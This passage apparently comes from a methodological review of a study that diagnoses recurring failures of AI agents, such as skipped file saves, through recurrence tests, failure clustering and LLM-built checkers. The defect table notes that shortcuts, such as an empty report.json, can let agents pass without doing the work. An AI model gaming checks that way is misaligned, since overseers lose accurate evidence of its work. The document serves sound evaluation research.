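- the trigger, a task condition under which the error arises, here the requirement to deliver a file
- the correction, which is to write the file

If the budget allows, the software then has at least three new tasks built that keep the trigger but change other details. For example, a task to analyze a CSV file might become one to query a database and write the result to a JSON file. The same agent attempts each new task three times, and a language model compares every attempt with the original explanation. The fault counts as recurring only if the agent again skips saving the file, not if it gets a total wrong or tries to write the file and fails. Several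 occurrences in one task count once.

The search produced 239 explanations, and 119 of them reached this stage within the budget. The table shows the rule and the results.

| Verdict | New tasks tested | New tasks showing the error | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three | Two thirds or more | 20 |
| Weak | At least three | Some, but less than two thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least three | None | 48 |
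| Unverified | Fewer than three | Any number | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough new tasks to test them, 51% described a fault that never recurred, and 21% met the criterion for agent behaviour. Each of the 94 came from a log and included an error, a trigger and a correction that a language model judged plausible. A developer who changed the agent in response to every such explanation would often be fixing a fault that may not happen again.

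### How strict is the recurrence rule?

The two-thirds criterion is less demanding than it sounds, because a task counts if the error appears in any one of its three attempts. If there are exactly three new tasks and the agent makes the error with the same probability in every attempt, the verdicts would be as follows.

| Chance of the error per attempt | Task-specific | Weak | Agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
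| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 20% | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

An agent that skips saving its report in 30% of its attempts would usually get the verdict "agent behaviour". That seems fair, since losing three reports in ten is a real problem, but the verdict doesn't mean that the agent makes the error most of the time.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. An agent that loses one report in ten would be labelled "task-specific" 39% of the time. That label suggests that something in the original task caused the failure, but the test showed only that the error didn't appear in about nine attempts. A new task may also have lacked whatever triggered the error. The 48 explanations in this row are therefore a mixture of one-off failures, rare recurring faults and unsuitable tests.

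The first row of the table also shows that even a small error rate in the language model that compares attempts could affect the results. If an error never recurred but the model wrongly reported it in 10% of attempts, 18% of explanations would still count as agent behaviour. Among 94 explanations, that would be 17, not far below the 20 in the results. Nothing suggests that the model is this inaccurate, but the study includes no human check of its comparisons.

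### Incomplete work in 163 varieties

A missing report is only one form of incomplete work. *ProbeAgent* groups failures with similar explanations to find out how many forms there are. Software turns each explanation into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and a language model decides many of the close cases. A further check splits any group unless its members are more similar to each other than to failures outside the group.

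The study compared these groups with eight broad categories on 961 failures. The category "incomplete" held 264 failures, which fell into 163 of the groups. Some agents kept planning a tool call without making it, which looks much like the knowing-doing gap. Others kept researching until the run ended and never created the required JSON file. In customer service, agents handed the customer to a human colleague and skipped the remaining steps. An instruction to save the file early might help the agents that kept researching, but it would not help an agent that never makes its first call.

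The number 163 shouldn't be taken as a count of distinct faults, because it depends on how strictly the software splits groups. Without the splitting check, the same 961 failures form 23 groups, one of which contains 650 failures. With the strictest setting in the study, they form 665 groups, and only 38 of those have more than one member. The check is useful, since removing it lowered agreement with the language model's own comparisons from about 92% to 78%, but someone still has to choose how finely it should separate failures.

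Most groups are also very small. The study divides the full collection of 1,244 failures, from 22 combinations of model and harness, into 565 groups, and gives what it calls failure-mode descriptions for 536 of them. But 361 of the groups contain a single failure, and 404 have no recurrence test linked to any member. Only 33 groups have a linked test that met the criterion for agent behaviour. If a failure mode has to be a recurring pattern, these 33 groups have the best evidence of being one.

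The range of starting points was also narrow. In a breakdown covering 16 of the 22 combinations, five original tasks supplied about 94% of the groups, and a banking support conversation supplied the most, with 162. Long tasks can fail in many slightly different ways, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong in those five tasks than of how common each fault is in general.

### Tests that blame the wrong party

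Suppose an agent is told to save its results as JSON, but the checking program looks for a file called report.json. An agent that saves results.json has followed the instructions but fails. Someone reading the log could conclude that the agent never delivered the required file. If the new tasks have the same defect, the "error" will recur and look like a stable habit of the agent.

This is a real danger, because language models often build faulty tests. In 349 of 1,451 rounds of building and revising tasks, the reference solution or the do-nothing agent gave the wrong result. The reviewing model rejected 638 (58%) of the remaining 1,102 rounds, although their tests had passed those checks. One task could go through up to five rounds, so 638 is not a count of separate tests. The table lists the main defects, and a round could have more than one. The last column is an interpretation of how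 each defect would usually distort a diagnosis.

| Defect | Rounds | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut passes without the intended work | 565 | Hides a fault |
| The checker doesn't evaluate the requested outcome | 323 | Hides a fault |
| The checker has an unstated requirement | 255 | Creates a false fault |
| The instructions omit a necessary rule | 220 | Creates a false fault |
| The instructions can't be followed as written | 92 | Creates a false fault |
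| The task gives away its solution | 51 | Hides a fault |

The most common defect, the shortcut, would make an agent look better than it is. If an empty report.json were enough to pass, an agent could skip the computation without failing the test. Running the reference solution and the do-nothing agent can't reveal this, because neither uses the shortcut. The unstated requirements and missing rules instead create false diagnoses. The reference solution doesn't reliably catch these either, because the model that writes it has information about what the checker requires.

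The review evidently removed many bad tests, but some remained. The researchers checked 20 tasks from the final collection by hand and found defects in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had an unclear output format. Some checkers required exact spacing or a field order that the instructions didn't specify. Because the sample was only 20 tasks, the true share with such defects could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

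A separate classification of 940 failures attributes only 1.9% to formatting and 3.1% to the harness. The figures can be compatible if agents usually guess the expected format, so that the defects seldom cause failures. But the classification may also miss some false failures. In one of the larger groups, with 11 failures, agents left generated or modified files outside the permitted place. This is a fault in the agents only if the task clearly stated where files could go.

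Before accepting a diagnosis, developers can have someone read the instructions without seeing the checking program and list everything a correct result must contain. If the checker requires something that isn't on the list, the failure is weak evidence of a fault in the agent.

### Who judges the judge?

GPT-5.6 Sol builds the tests, reviews them, explains the failures, compares them and writes the group descriptions. It is also one of the models the study tests. Using separate sessions reduces the risk that the reviewer approves the builder's work without proper scrutiny, but two sessions of the same model are likely to miss some of the same errors. For example, if the model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, it could build a test on that misreading, approve the test and then attribute the failure to an agent that read the instruction correctly.

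Most of the reported accuracy also comes from the same model's judgements. The researchers set aside a quarter of the failures and had the model assign them to existing descriptions, then compare each one with a member of the chosen group. The two judgements agreed 88.5% of the time. This figure mainly measures the model's consistency, and it excludes failures that the model couldn't assign to any description.

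In the human check, two annotators read 30 failures, each paired with its assigned description and a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One annotator accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives. The average acceptance rate of 90% is encouraging, but with only 30 failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Each annotator accepted or was unsure about the other five alternatives, so some descriptions don't clearly distinguish similar errors.

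These people judged only whether a description fitted a failure. The recurrence results depend on whether the new tasks preserved the trigger and whether the error really recurred, which they didn't check. People could feasibly check both for the 20 explanations that met the criterion and a similar number that never recurred, and this would probably tell us more than another 30 descriptions.

### Testing the trigger and the correction

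If all these judgements are right, a recurrence shows that the agent makes the same error in several settings, but not that the proposed trigger causes it. Every new task contains the trigger, so an agent that makes the error with or without it would produce the same result. Schmied and colleagues had stronger evidence about copying because they changed one feature of a bandit history and kept the rest the same.

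The trigger for the missing report is the requirement to deliver a file. Comparing tasks with and without that requirement would be uninformative, because an agent can't leave out a file that nobody asked for. A better experiment would keep the requirement and vary something that might explain the omission, such as the length of the computation or whether the request for the file comes at the beginning or end of the instructions.

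The harness is another possible cause. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs with the Terminus 2 harness, compared with 12% to 13% in three other harnesses. It also had 105 recorded failures with Terminus 2 and between 30 and 40 with each of the others. A run that hits its time limit just before the save leaves no file behind. This could happen in every new task, and the explanation would then count as agent behaviour even if a longer limit would solve the problem.

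The recurrence test also leaves each explanation's proposed correction untested, because it runs the agent unchanged. In their map tasks, Park and colleagues tested a correction by adding a structured memory to the harness and measuring how far the errors fell. For the missing report, researchers could change the harness so that a run cannot end until the file exists, then run the same new tasks with and without this rule.

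Files would then appear more often almost by definition, so it would be more useful to measure whether their contents are correct. Many empty or wrong files would suggest that the agent had stopped because it couldn't finish the computation.
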